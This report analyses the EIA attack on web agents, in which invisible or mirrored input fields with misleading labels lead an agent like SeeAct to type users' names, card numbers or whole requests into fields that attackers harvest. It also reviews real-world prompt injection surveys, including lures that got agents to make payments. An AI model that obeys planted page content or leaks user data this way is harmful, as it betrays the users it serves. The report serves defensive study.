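# Planted input fields: how manipulated web page markup misdirects browsing agents, and how well filtering protects them

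## How a web agent chooses the field it types into

A web agent is a program that uses a language model to read web pages and to click, type and navigate for a user. People often use one to fill in forms, such as those for booking a flight, ordering from a shop or signing up for a service. The agent has to choose which field to type the user's name, email address or card number into, and many agents pick it from a list that software extracts from the page's code. Anyone who can change that code can add an input field to the list. If the agent picks the added field, it types the user's data where an attacker can collect it.

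In *EIA* (Environmental Injection Attack), Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested planted fields of this kind against SeeAct, a research agent from Ohio State University. SeeAct is a good agent to learn from because its designers published every stage, including the prompts, and many newer agents still share its central step, choosing an element from a list.

### From markup to the visible page

A web page reaches the browser as markup, text in which tags mark each heading, link, button and box. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a page in Mozilla's reference for web developers, the browser converts the markup into a tree of objects called the Document Object Model (DOM), which holds all the elements, their attributes and their text. The browser then uses the DOM and style rules written in a language called CSS to draw the page that the user sees.

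A box that accepts typing is an input element, and a person knows what to type in it from the label beside it. In the markup, the developer links the two by placing the input inside a label element or by writing the input's identifier into the label. MDN's *Text labels and names* advises developers to keep the label visible.

The aria-label attribute is another way to name an element. It holds a name for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users, and the browser does not display it on the screen. The standard use, according to MDN's *aria-label*, is for a button that shows only an icon and so has no text to serve as its name. But the attribute also works on elements that do have text, and Boxhall, Gash and Kearney explain in *ARIA labels and relationships* that it overrides any native label. A button can therefore show one name on the screen and give a different one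 to software.

Screen readers work from the accessibility tree, a shorter tree that the browser derives from the DOM. Each object in it has a name, a description, a role (button, text box, link) and a state, such as ticked or unticked. According to Mozilla Hacks' *How accessibility trees inform assistive tech*, the tree often also records what one can do with an element, such as type into a text input. Builders of web agents took an interest in the tree because this information comes close to a list of possible actions.

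CSS lets a developer set an element's opacity anywhere from 0 to 1. At 0 the element is fully transparent, but Liao and colleagues point out that it remains in the DOM and still takes up space on the page.

### A checkout page as a list

Take the checkout page of an online shop, like the GameStop page that Liao and colleagues use as their illustration. The user has told the agent to order a game and have it sent to Jane Doe. On the screen is an ordinary delivery form with a box labelled "Recipient name". A simplified version of the list that the agent chooses from might look like this:

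```
1. <a> Return to cart </a>
2. <input recipient name />
3. <input street address />
4. <input zip code />
5. <button> Continue to payment </button>
6. None of the other options match the correct element
```

Lines 1 to 5 are candidate elements, each reduced to its tag and a few words from its text and attributes. Line 6 lets the model choose none of them.

Real lists are messier. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SeeAct, includes one from the site Thumbtack with sixteen elements plus a "none" option. Two of the sixteen are zip code inputs, two are "Search" buttons, and two contain only a comma. Near-duplicates therefore appear even on pages that nobody has manipulated, and an agent that treated every duplicate as an attack would struggle to complete ordinary tasks.

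### One step of SeeAct

SeeAct uses a multimodal model, one that accepts images as well as text; in the original experiments this was mainly OpenAI's GPT-4V. At each step the agent has to produce an action that a browser can carry out, and such an action has three parts: the element *e* to act on, the operation *o* (click, type or select) and the value *v*, for example the text to type. Liao and colleagues write the whole step as

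> a = π({i, h}, T, A)

where *a* is the next action, *i* is the screenshot of the current page, *h* is its HTML (the markup), *T* is the user's request and *A* is the record of actions so far. The letter π stands for the agent's policy, meaning whatever procedure turns those inputs into an action. The screenshot is itself a product of the markup, i = φ(h), with φ for the browser's rendering. So *i* and *h* describe the same page, but *h* can contain things that φ leaves no trace of in *i*.

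SeeAct splits the step into two stages. In the formulas below a tilde marks a description in words, as in Zheng and colleagues' notation (Liao and colleagues underline instead):

> Action generation: (ẽ, õ, ṽ) = π₁({i}, T, A)
>
> Action grounding: (e, o, v) = π₂({i, h}, (ẽ, õ, ṽ), T, A)

During action generation, the model uses the screenshot, the request and the history to describe its next action in words. The markup *h* is not an input to π₁. On the checkout page, the output would be something like "type Jane Doe into the Recipient name box in the delivery form", which a browser cannot execute.

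Action grounding turns the sentence into a browser event. Zheng and colleagues report that simple string parsing recovers the operation and the value reasonably well. The element *e* is harder to recover, because the description "the Recipient name box" has to be matched to one particular object in the DOM. The model receives the candidate list as a multiple-choice question, along with the screenshot and its own description. The prompt instructs it to locate each choice on the screenshot, one by one, and then pick the match. If several choices match, it should look again and take the most likely. For the checkout page the answer is option 2, TYPE, "Jane Doe", and the agent passes that triple to the browser.

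The instruction to locate each choice on the screenshot could help the model avoid invisible elements, since a transparent field can't be seen there, but no code checks the model's answer against the image. Zheng and colleagues also noticed that when a page had several identical elements, such as three "Schedule" buttons, the model could not tell them apart from the list and tended to choose the first.

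Agents that can see the page still choose from a text list of elements because the other automated methods tested did worse. Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of grounding on 30 tasks from each of three test sets, counting a step as a success only if both the element and the operation were right. When GPT-4V chose from a text list, it succeeded in 32.7% to 42.0% of steps, depending on the test set. The rate was 13.9% to 23.7% when it had to give the number of a box drawn on the screenshot, and 12.1% to 19.0% when it described the element's type and text and the DOM was searched for a match. When a human did the grounding from the model's own descriptions, the rate was 61.9% to 65.0%.

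These scores come from a 2023 model and are a poor guide to how well agents perform in 2026, but the gap between them shows where SeeAct was weak. It often planned the right step and then picked the wrong element, even on pages that nobody had tampered with. An attacker who targets grounding is therefore targeting the stage that was already weaker.

### How software makes the candidate list

Web pages are too long to give to a model whole, or at least they were for the models of 2023. A single screen in Zheng and colleagues' paper contains 423 HTML elements, which come to 186,490 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) as text and 1,445 as an image. Some step therefore has to shorten the list of elements before the model chooses one.

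SeeAct borrows that step from earlier work at the same university. In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) collected 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, along with the actions people took to complete them, and used this data to build an agent named MindAct. The reduction happens in two passes. In the first, simple rules keep only the elements that are visible and carry meaning, judged by their attributes, text and neighbours. This cuts the average page from 1,135 elements to 580, and in the training data it kept the element the task called for 94.7% of the time.

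A small language model, a version of DeBERTa with 86 million parameters, then ranks the remaining elements. For each element, the software builds a short text from the tag, the element's own text, its most informative attribute values, and similar text for its parent and children in the DOM. It pairs this text with a query made up of the user's request and the previous actions, and the model scores each pair. The model was trained with the correct element as a positive example and randomly drawn elements from the same page as negatives. When the agent runs, the software keeps the fifty elements with the highest scores.

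Deng and colleagues found that the right element was among the ranker's fifty candidates in 88.9% of steps for new tasks on familiar websites, 85.3% for websites the ranker had not seen in training, and 85.7% for whole subject areas it had not seen. So in about 11 to 15 steps out of 100, the model that makes the final choice cannot pick the right element. It should answer "none" in those cases, but it may not. In the variant with numbered boxes, Zheng and colleagues examined 100 cases where a correct plan led to a wrong element, and in 54% of them the target had no number and GPT-4V made one up.

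MindAct shows its fifty candidates to the larger model five at a time, with a "none" option in each group, and repeats the process with the chosen candidates until one is left. SeeAct uses groups of 17 options, so three groups cover the fifty.

The evidence is mixed on whether the ranking is worthwhile. Deng and colleagues found that filtering the page first made large models more accurate and cheaper to run, but *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) reports that MindAct's candidate step significantly degraded the performance of a later agent, Agent Workflow Memory, on the same dataset. A plausible explanation is that the ranker's misses do more harm when the model that follows it is stronger.

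The ranker scores how well an element fits the task, using the user's request, the action history and text from the page's markup. Its input includes no image of the screen and no information about who put the element on the page, so a planted field whose attributes name exactly the data that the task requires should, if anything, rank high. Ranking still offers some protection because it can remove fields that the task has no use for. The earlier clean-up is meant to keep visible elements, but its purpose was to shorten pages, and in Liao and colleagues' experiments SeeAct's choices still included fields with an opacity of 0.

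### What other agents read

Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues (2025), in *FocusAgent*, sort the inputs of web agents into accessibility trees, DOMs and screenshots. The accessibility tree is appealing because it is roughly ten times shorter than the DOM, though it still often runs to tens of thousands of tokens. Their own agent uses it, as do the standard agents for WebArena and WorkArena, two common test suites. Using the tree does not by itself protect an agent, because the names in it come from the same markup, including aria-labels, and making an element transparent does not normally remove it from the tree.

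*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes two common types of current web agent. A browser-use agent gets a screenshot and a list of interactive DOM elements, each with an index number, a role and a label, and it specifies its target by index number. A computer-use agent gets only the screenshot and specifies its target by screen coordinates.

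| What the agent reads | How it names its target | Can hidden markup affect its choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked DOM elements (MindAct) | Option in a multiple-choice question | Yes |
| Screenshot, then screenshot and ranked DOM elements (SeeAct) | Option in a multiple-choice question | Yes, during grounding |
| Accessibility tree (FocusAgent) | Element in the tree | Yes |
| Screenshot and indexed element list (browser-use agents) | Index number | Yes, if the software that builds the list keeps hidden elements |
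| Screenshot only (computer-use agents) | Screen coordinates | No, but markup still determines what a click does |

The last row needs a qualification. A computer-use agent cannot be drawn to a label that it never reads, but its click lands on whatever element the browser has at the coordinates it chose, and that could be a transparent element placed over the genuine box. Zhang and colleagues use a related gap in their tests. The address a button links to is in the HTML but not in the screenshot, so an agent that sees only pixels clicks without knowing where the button leads.

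Browser-use agents are the current systems most similar to SeeAct, but one difference probably makes them more vulnerable. SeeAct decides what to type before it sees any markup, so a fully invisible field can change where the text goes but has little effect on the text itself. An agent that receives the screenshot and the element list together, and decides everything in one pass, sees a hidden label while it is still working out what to do. Liao and colleagues ran their experiments only on SeeAct, though they argue that the attack carries over to any agent that reads screenshots or HTML.

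There is little reason to expect agents to stop reading markup. Kerboua and colleagues cite 2025 work by Enomoto and others, which found that weaker models do better with compact inputs while stronger ones can gain from the full HTML. Anyone responsible for an agent should therefore check what the model receives, usually by logging its exact input at one step of a form and comparing it line by line with the screen.

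Suppose the checkout page's markup contains a second input, also named "recipient name", with an opacity of 0 and placed just above the genuine one. The user sees the same delivery form as before, perhaps with an odd gap. SeeAct's screenshot shows that form too, so the agent correctly plans to type Jane Doe into the Recipient name box. But two lines of the candidate list now fit that description, and the user, who sees only the rendered page, can't tell that the agent had to choose between them.

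## Decide who could plant a field and what they would gain

Only someone who can change the checkout page could have added the duplicate "recipient name" field. That could be the shop's own developer, the developer of a code library the shop uses, a company whose advert or chat widget appears on the page, or a customer who writes a review. These people control very different amounts of the page, and a filter that stops one may not stop another, so it makes sense to decide whom to worry about before choosing a filter.

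General classifications of attackers are too coarse to distinguish between the people who might plant a field. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort attackers by their access to the agent. External attackers can only change material that the agent may read, user-level attackers can write part of its input, and internal attackers can reach components such as its model or memory. They describe the external attacker as the most constrained but highly realistic. Everyone who might plant a field is an external attacker under this classification.

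### What EIA assumes about the attacker

Liao and colleagues consider two ways the field could get onto the page. In one, a malicious developer adds it during a routine update, for profit. In the other, honest developers build the site with a contaminated library, a package of ready-made code that someone has tampered with. They cite the backdoor in XZ, a library widely used in Linux, as evidence that tampering can go unnoticed. XZ is not a web library, so the example supports the general risk but is not a known case of planted fields.

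The attacker in this model knows what the site is for, but not what the user has asked for or what the agent has done so far. That knowledge is enough on a delivery form, because every agent that places an order will need to enter a recipient's name, and one planted field can target all of them.

The attack must also let the agent finish its task, since a user whose order fails may notice and blacklist the site. Liao and colleagues meet this condition with JavaScript code that runs in the browser. One second after the agent stops typing, the code sends the text to an outside site and deletes the planted field, and the agent carries on with the form.

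The attacker wants either a single item of personal data, such as an email address or a card number, or the user's whole request, such as a request to book a flight from Columbus to Los Angeles on 15 May with a given email address. Liao and colleagues consider the whole request harder to steal and potentially more harmful if stolen, because it ties the personal data to the user's plans.

### Four kinds of attacker

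To be useful, a planted field has to accept the agent's typing and then send the text to the attacker. Markup alone is enough to accept the typing, but sending the text is much easier with script. The table below adds two kinds of attacker that EIA leaves out and splits embedded third parties by how the site includes them.

| Attacker | Markup under their control | Script under their control | Can they place a working field beside a genuine one? |
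|---|---|---|---|
| Site owner or developer | The whole page, or the parts they work on | The same | Yes |
| Author of a contaminated library | Whatever their script adds to the page | Runs with the page's full rights | Yes |
| Third party loaded as a script | Whatever their script adds to the page | Runs with the page's full rights | Yes |
| Third party confined to a frame | The inside of the frame | The inside of the frame | No, but a field in the frame may reach the agent's list |
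| User who posts content | Text, sometimes with limited formatting | Normally none | Normally no |

A dishonest site owner gains little from a planted field, because the owner's server already receives whatever the agent types into the genuine form. The field is only useful to the owner for collecting information that the form doesn't ask for. A rogue developer could gain more. Someone who can edit the checkout page may have no access to the customer database, and a planted field would send a copy of the data somewhere they can read it. A filter that relies on the honest-owner assumption trusts the parts of the page the owner controls, so it covers neither case.

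An attacker who contaminates a library doesn't need to know which sites will use it. The library's script can wait until a page has loaded, look for a field worth copying and insert the copy next to it. In the finished DOM, that copy looks the same as a field the site's own code added.

The power that advertisers and other embedded companies have over a page depends on how the site embeds their content. An advert often sits in a frame, which is a separate page displayed inside a rectangle of the main one. If the frame comes from a different web address, the browser's same-origin policy stops it from reading or changing the page around it. The advert can still contain an input field, and if the agent's software merges the elements of all frames into one list, that field could end up a few lines away from the genuine one. Chat widgets and visitor-statistics tools usually arrive as a script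 that the site loads directly into its page, which gives their suppliers the same power as the author of a contaminated library.

Dishonest advertisers have already begun to write text aimed at AI systems. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, describes a scam page for "military glasses", first reported in December 2025, with hidden instructions for AI ad reviewers to approve it. The instructions were not aimed at agents that fill in forms, and Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed ad reviewer.

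People who post reviews, comments or listings normally control the least of the page. Most sites strip script and form elements from posts before publishing them, leaving only text and simple formatting. These people can plant a field only if the site's cleaning is faulty or unusually permissive. They could, however, write a message that persuades the agent to put its user's details into a genuine field where they don't belong, such as a public comment box. A candidate filter that looks for planted fields would miss this, since the comment box is visible and belongs to the site.

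### Whether script makes the planted field unnecessary

Both of EIA's attackers can run script on the page, so they seem to have no reason to lure the agent into a second field. Script can already read whatever anyone types into the genuine field, and thieves have collected card numbers from human shoppers this way for years.

Liao and colleagues concede that, under the same threat model, traditional attacks such as a disguised script can take the individual items that an agent types, just as they can from a person. But they reply that a script watching the form can't read the user's whole request, because the user gives it to the agent and never types it on the page. The attacker gets the request only if the agent can be induced to write it out.

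That reply is correct, but it applies to fewer cases than it first appears to. In the flight example, the airline's form asks for the route, date and email address, so a script could collect them one at a time. The whole request is worth more to an attacker only if it contains something the site doesn't need, such as the reason for the trip, a spending limit or details meant for another site. EIA obtained the whole request in at most 16% of steps, and only with a faintly visible field. So for an agent built like SeeAct, stealing the whole request, which an ordinary script can't do, leaves a trace on the screen. That may not hold for browser-use agents, which read markup while they plan.

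They also suggest that injected elements could mislead an agent into buying the wrong item, which they again say traditional attacks can't do. This claim is less convincing, because a script that controls the page can change what a button orders.

The objection has a better answer in the case of card numbers. Many shops let a payment company supply the card fields in a separate frame, and the same-origin policy prevents scripts in the shop's page from reading the number. A planted card field outside the frame would get round that protection. Thieves already show people fake payment forms for the same purpose, but a person has to be able to see the form, whereas an agent might fill in an invisible one. This argument is based on how browsers separate frames; EIA's experiments did not examine it.

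The objection implies a limit on what any filter can achieve. Suppose a filter removes every planted field from a page that also runs a hostile script. The agent types the name and address into the genuine form, and the script reads them there. The filter has protected the rest of the request, and possibly the card number, but not the data the task required the agent to enter.

### An attacker with markup but no script

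Some attackers can add markup but can't run code. For example, a marketplace might remove scripts from its sellers' listings but overlook form elements. A malicious seller there can't read the genuine field, so in principle they have more to gain from a planted field than an attacker who can run scripts.

Retrieving the text is difficult for the attacker. An input in the site's own form sends its contents to the site's server, which doesn't help the attacker. An input in a separate form can send its contents to the attacker's server, but only when someone submits that form. So the agent has to make a second mistake, by clicking a planted button or pressing Enter in the planted field. Submitting a form also normally loads a new page, which would interrupt the checkout and break EIA's condition that the task continues undisturbed.

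Liao and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent types the right text into the planted field, whether or not the text leaves the page. Their success rates would therefore overstate how much an attacker who cannot run scripts could steal. A defender who faces only this kind of attacker can also intervene when a form is about to send data to an unfamiliar address.

### What researchers have found on real websites

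The survey *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 15,387 instructions to AI systems on 11,722 web pages. It drew mainly on 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public web crawl from October 2025. About 70% of the instructions were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments in the markup or the headers sent with a page.

Site operators placed 78.4% of the hidden instructions, contributors to platforms (such as people posting jobs or marketplace listings) 20.1%, and users leaving comments 1.4%. Many operators wanted to spoil the output of programs that copy their content, or to forbid the copying. Only 13 of the 15,387 instructions were attempts to steal data; nine targeted the AI system's own instructions and four targeted secrets.

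The closest thing to a planted field in this survey is a trap for bots. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions in sign-up forms, forums and job applications that tell an AI system to include a certain word in its answer, which reveals that no human filled in the form. Three instructions were also inside a textarea, the element for multi-line text boxes, but the count covers only where the text was, so it doesn't show whether the box was there to collect data.

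Two further reports appeared in the same week of April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google searched several monthly snapshots of the public web for known phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches and then checked the results by hand. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no absolute numbers with that figure, so the category's size is unclear. Attempts at data theft were few and unsophisticated, and the example Google printed was a website author's experiment.

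The other report, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at the security company Forcepoint, examined ten cases individually. Four were in markup comments, four in elements hidden by styling, one in a metadata tag and one in plain view, and none used an input field. The most specific gave an agent step-by-step instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) covers two campaigns on sites the attackers had set up themselves. One site posed as the documentation of a Python library and used off-screen text and search engine metadata to instruct agents to buy a $3 licence. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included hidden text claiming it was the official site. Zscaler tested the first site on 26 models, using an agent that could make payments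 in a sandbox without a spending limit, and 4 of them paid. In the DeBank test, two models judged the fake site legitimate, but none did when they also had the real site for comparison.

The payment scam most resembles the attack in this report, since it ends with an agent handing over something of value. But the page also showed its payment options to human visitors, and the attacker owned the whole site, so there was no genuine field to imitate.

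None of these reports describes an input field planted to catch an agent's typing. The observed cases used text, nearly all of it hidden. This offers limited reassurance because the searches were poorly suited to finding planted fields. Khodayari and colleagues, Google and Sewani all looked for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", whereas EIA's wording for stealing a single item reads like ordinary guidance on a form. The two large surveys also relied on an archive that skips pages behind a login and saves pages as the server sends them, so it would not contain a field that a script inserts into a checkout page after loading.

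## How a planted field draws the agent's choice, and how often

The surveys of real websites found no planted fields, so the evidence on how well such fields work comes from experiments. Liao and colleagues ran the main experiment in 2024 on models that are now old, so their success rates are a poor guide to today's agents. Their explanation of why an agent picks the wrong field is more relevant today, because many agents still choose an element from a list.

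### The altered checkout page

EIA treats the altered page as the output of a function, with a prime marking whatever the attack has changed:

> h′ = E(h, PI, α, β)

Here *h* is the original markup, and PI is the persuasive instruction, a short text meant to draw the agent to the planted field. α is the field's opacity, β is its position on the page, and E is the method the attacker uses to build it.

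For the duplicate name field on the checkout page, α is 0, β is the spot just above the genuine field, and the instruction is a single sentence marking the copy as the right place for the recipient's name. The agent's list now looks roughly like this:

```
1. <a> Return to cart </a>
2. <input recipient name [label marking this as the place for the name] />
3. <input recipient name />
4. <input street address />
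5. <input zip code />
6. <button> Continue to payment </button>
7. None of the other options match the correct element
```

Line 2 is the planted field. It fits SeeAct's plan to type Jane Doe into the Recipient name box at least as well as line 3 does, and arguably better, since its label repeats what the agent has just planned to do. If the agent takes the bait, the grounding stage becomes

> (e′, o, v) = π₂({i, h′}, (ẽ, õ, ṽ), T, A)

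and only the element is wrong. The operation (type) and the value (Jane Doe) are what a correct step would have produced, which is why the attacker receives clean, usable data.

*In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (2025), which repeats the attack on SeeAct to test a defence, traces the problem to a missing link between the agent's two inputs. The screenshot doesn't mark which list entry belongs to which box, so an agent faced with two name fields has no sure way to tell the genuine one from the copy. A careful present-day model might notice that the list has two name fields where the screenshot shows one box, and suspect the more insistently worded label. But it would still be guessing, so the paper counts a defence as successful when the agent picks "none" and types nothing.

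### A new form or a copy

Form injection adds a new form with its own input field to the page. The instruction goes in either the form's text or an aria-label. Forms are the usual way to submit data on the web, so a form is a believable place for an agent to type. However, the added form may not match the names and styling on the rest of the page.

Mirror injection instead copies the genuine field, including its style and naming, and adds only an extra attribute, such as an aria-label, that contains the instruction. The method also works on sites that collect data without a form element, because the attacker copies whatever element the site uses.

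In both cases the instruction reads like ordinary guidance. Labels show what goes where, and a developer who cares about blind users might well write an aria-label with almost the same wording. The sentence contains no command to ignore the user and no outside address. It is false only because another field on the page is the right one, which a reader cannot tell from the label alone. Liao and colleagues chose the wording partly so that a simple keyword filter would not catch it.

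The instruction for stealing the whole request is much cruder. It is a fake alert, written in capitals, with an order to the agent to verify its identity by typing out the task it was given. Liao and colleagues found by trial that the capitals and the identity check raised the success rate. The text would probably alarm a person who saw it on a checkout page.

EIA's script sends the text and deletes the planted field once the typing stops, so the agent doesn't have to press a button. When SeeAct next looks at the page, the list contains one recipient name field, and the agent's record shows that it has already typed the name.

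### The test on 177 steps

Liao and colleagues took 177 action steps from Mind2Web in which the agent has to enter personal data. GPT-4 and GPT-4o flagged likely steps, and the researchers checked each one by hand. They rebuilt the pages from saved snapshots, with the task's earlier actions already carried out, and used a script to insert the planted field. All the personal data was invented.

SeeAct ran on three models: OpenAI's GPT-4V and two open models, Llava-1.6-Mistral-7B and the much larger Llava-1.6-Qwen-72B. The planted field went into one of eight positions. Two were the very top and bottom of the page. The other six were above or below the genuine field, either directly next to it or one or two levels of nesting further away in the DOM.

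An attack counted as successful if the agent chose the planted field and typed a value that scored above 0.95 for similarity to the true one, where 1 means identical. The margin is meant to allow for differences in spacing, but a name as short as Jane Doe has to match exactly, because a single wrong letter brings the score below 0.95.

The table gives the rates for four of the eight positions, the mean over all eight, and how often the model completed the same steps correctly when there was no attack.

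| Model and method | Top of page | Just above | Just below | Bottom of page | Mean of eight | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, form with text | 46% | 67% | 66% | 12% | 45% | 78% |
| GPT-4V, form with aria-label | 55% | 55% | 40% | 18% | 44% | 78% |
| GPT-4V, mirror | 44% | 70% | 25% | 4% | 38% | 78% |
| Llava-Qwen-72B, form with text | 16% | 49% | 42% | 10% | 35% | 55% |
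| Llava-Qwen-72B, form with aria-label | 23% | 34% | 8% | 7% | 22% | 55% |
| Llava-Qwen-72B, mirror | 4% | 43% | 7% | 1% | 18% | 55% |
| Llava-Mistral-7B, form with text | 13% | 16% | 14% | 1% | 11% | 10% |
| Llava-Mistral-7B, form with aria-label | 7% | 7% | 3% | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| Llava-Mistral-7B, mirror | 9% | 8% | 1% | 0% | 5% | 10% |

Without an attack, GPT-4V scored 78%, about twice what Zheng and colleagues measured for SeeAct on web tasks in general, presumably because typing a known name into a labelled box is easier than the average step.

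Averaged over all positions, mirror injection was the weakest of the three methods for every model. It reached 70%, the figure people quote from this experiment, with GPT-4V when placed just above the genuine field. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that a close copy fools the agent best, but a form with text reached 67% in the same position, a difference of about five steps out of 177.

### Why position matters so much

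Across all models and methods, the attack worked in 39% of steps when the planted field was just above the genuine one, 23% when it was just below and 6% when it was at the bottom of the page. Liao and colleagues suggest that the higher position works better partly because the model reads the planted field first and tends to choose the first element that fits. Zheng and colleagues had seen the same tendency on unaltered pages with several identical buttons.

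The habit doesn't affect all three methods equally. For GPT-4V, moving a mirrored field from just above the genuine one to just below it cut the rate from 70% to 25%, while the same move barely changed the rate for a form with text (67% to 66%). With Llava-Qwen-72B, the rate for the form with an aria-label fell from 34% to 8%, almost as steeply as for the mirrored field. So the order seems to matter much more when the instruction is in an attribute than when it is in the form's text, whether or not the field is a copy. Liao and colleagues don't discuss this pattern, and the experiment wasn't designed to explain it.

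The success rate at the most effective position is a better guide to the risk than the mean, since an attacker who can run a script on the page decides where the field goes. The 38% mean for GPT-4V's mirrored fields includes placements that a competent attacker would avoid.

The variance for that row also needs correcting. Liao and colleagues report 0.461, but values between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. Recalculating it from the row's eight rates gives about 0.04, so the likely cause is a misplaced decimal point. None of their conclusions depend on the error, and the corrected variance is still the largest of the nine rows.

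All these rates are for a single step with a single planted field. A checkout form asks for several items, and a hostile library could put a copy next to each of them. If an attack worked 25% of the time on each of five fields, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of losing at least one item would be about 76%. The outcomes are probably not independent, since an agent that falls for one copy is likely to fall for the next, but the risk for a whole form is still higher than for one step. Liao and colleagues say they did not explore attacks at several points on a page.

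### Why the invisible field never obtained the whole request

With the opacity at 0, no attack stole the whole request from any of the three models in any of the eight positions. The agent often picked the planted field, but it then typed the recipient's name there, as it had planned, and ignored the instruction to write out its task.

This happens because SeeAct first decides what to type from the screenshot alone, which doesn't show the text of an invisible instruction. The grounding stage then mostly follows that plan.

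To get round this, Liao and colleagues raised the opacity to 0.2, which makes the text faint but legible to a model that reads images well. They call the variant Relaxed-EIA. The instruction now appears in the screenshot and can change the plan itself:

> (ẽ′, õ′, ṽ′) = π₁({i′}, T, A), where i′ = φ(h′) and α > 0

GPT-4V then typed the whole request into the planted field in up to 16% of steps. The rate was highest when the planted field was below the genuine one. Position mattered less than before, as expected if the model now finds the text by looking at the page instead of going down a list. GPT-4V still sometimes chose the planted field without typing the request into it. Both Llava models stayed at zero, which Liao and colleagues attribute to the models' weaker ability to read text in images and follow instructions.

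The zero rate for invisible fields may not hold for browser-use agents, because they read markup while they plan. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on one.

### What happened after the typing

EIA is designed to leave the user's task undisturbed, so Liao and colleagues checked whether SeeAct, running on GPT-4V, took an acceptable next action after a successful attack. It nearly always did, as the share of steps in which the attack succeeded and the next action was acceptable was very close to the attack's overall success rate.

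This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the next action counted as acceptable if it matched what the agent would have done without the attack or was any of the remaining correct actions in the task. An agent that went straight on to the street address would pass. But the name went into the planted field, so the genuine field is still empty, and a real shop would reject the form. The agent would then have to notice the error and type the name again. It might well do that without the user finding out, but a test that runs one step at a time on saved pages can't show whether it does. Liao and colleagues say that a full assessment needs complete tasks on live pages.

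A later study, *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), followed attacks through to the end of the task, although it used misleading text instead of planted fields. The text presents the attacker's goal to the agent as a necessary step in the user's own task. *WebTrap* tested this with the model DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus in simulated websites. In the longest tasks, the agent completed both goals in 47.62% of runs and only the attacker's in 9.52%, so the user still got the expected result in about five out of six successful attacks. In tasks of medium length, that share fell to slightly less than half. An agent can therefore carry out the attacker's goal and still finish the user's task, but how often it does so depends on the task, and EIA's near-perfect figure for the next step probably overstates how often the whole task gets finished.

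A user might also notice the attack by looking at the page. A transparent field still takes up room, so the automatic script sometimes left an odd white gap, such as one above the recipient name on the GameStop page. Liao and colleagues therefore fitted the field to five pages by hand. On the HealthGrades, United Airlines, BenefitsCal and Amazon pages, they only had to choose a suitable position. On the GameStop page, they also had to adjust the field's size and exact placement. The altered pages look almost identical to the originals, and SeeAct leaked the personal data on four of the five.

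Five pages are too few to estimate a success rate, because four successes are compatible with anything from roughly 30% to nearly 100%. They do show that the attack can still work when the gap is hidden. Someone watching the agent's browser window could have caught the badly fitted versions, but would have seen very little sign of the attack on these five pages.

### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

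Liao and colleagues conclude from the table that more capable models are more vulnerable to EIA. The attack succeeded most often against GPT-4V, which was the best of the three at ordinary steps, and least often against Llava-Mistral-7B, which was the worst. If the pattern continued, agents built on the models of 2026 would be highly vulnerable.

Part of the pattern comes from how the study counts success. An attack succeeds only if the agent works out which data the form needs and types it accurately into the planted field. A model that gets only 10% of ordinary steps right will seldom do this in any field, planted or genuine, so its errors also protect its user's data.

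One rough correction is to divide each model's attack success rate by its success rate without an attack. For forms with text, averaged over the eight positions, the result is about 57% for GPT-4V and 63% for Llava-Qwen-72B, which makes the weaker model slightly more vulnerable. For mirrored fields, GPT-4V is more vulnerable, at about 49% compared with 33%. The correction is imperfect because an attack can succeed on a step that the model would otherwise have failed. When a form with text was placed just above the genuine field, the attack on Llava-Mistral-7B succeeded 16% of the time, but the model completed the step only 10% of the time without an attack. Still, the correction is enough to show that the raw rates exaggerate the trend.

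The remaining evidence is a comparison of three models from 2023 and 2024, built by different makers with different training. It suggests at most that a model needs a certain level of capability before it can fall for the attack, as with the faint text that only GPT-4V could read. It can't show what happens above that level.

Evidence from newer models points the other way, at least for injected instructions. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports no successes in 140 multi-step runs of hand-written browser attacks against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It also cites Anthropic's own tests, in which the success rate of browser attacks fell from 49.36% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% on Sonnet 4.6. The rate presumably fell because Anthropic had trained the newer model against such attacks.

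But the same two models did badly when Saban moved the attack to coding tasks and hid it in instruction files that the agent loads. The most effective attack method succeeded in all 40 runs on Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did worse still, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that greater capability makes a model more vulnerable. Resistance seems to depend on which attacks developers have trained a model to resist, and nobody has published evidence that they train models to resist planted fields.

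Forty of Saban's runs tested attacks similar to planted fields. He rewrote labels, filled in fields in advance, and added alert messages and scripts that react to typing. None of the attacks worked, but zero successes in 40 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%. More importantly, none of the changes he lists adds a second copy of a field that the task needs. He suggests that current models ignore content unrelated to their task and reject wording close to the attacks they saw in training. Neither behavior would obviously help against a mirrored field, which is closely related to the task and has a normal-looking label.

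### Attacks on fields and forms since EIA

No published study appears to have measured how well invisible planted fields work against an undefended agent running on a model from 2025 or 2026. Newer papers still use the name EIA, but not always for planted fields. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) uses it for any attack that reaches an agent through what the agent observes, and notes that research has moved towards attacks carried by images. In *The Long Con on the Web* (2026), the comparison attack called EIA is an instruction written to suit the page and placed on a page of its own, with no planted field. A success rate reported for EIA may therefore not involve form fields at all.

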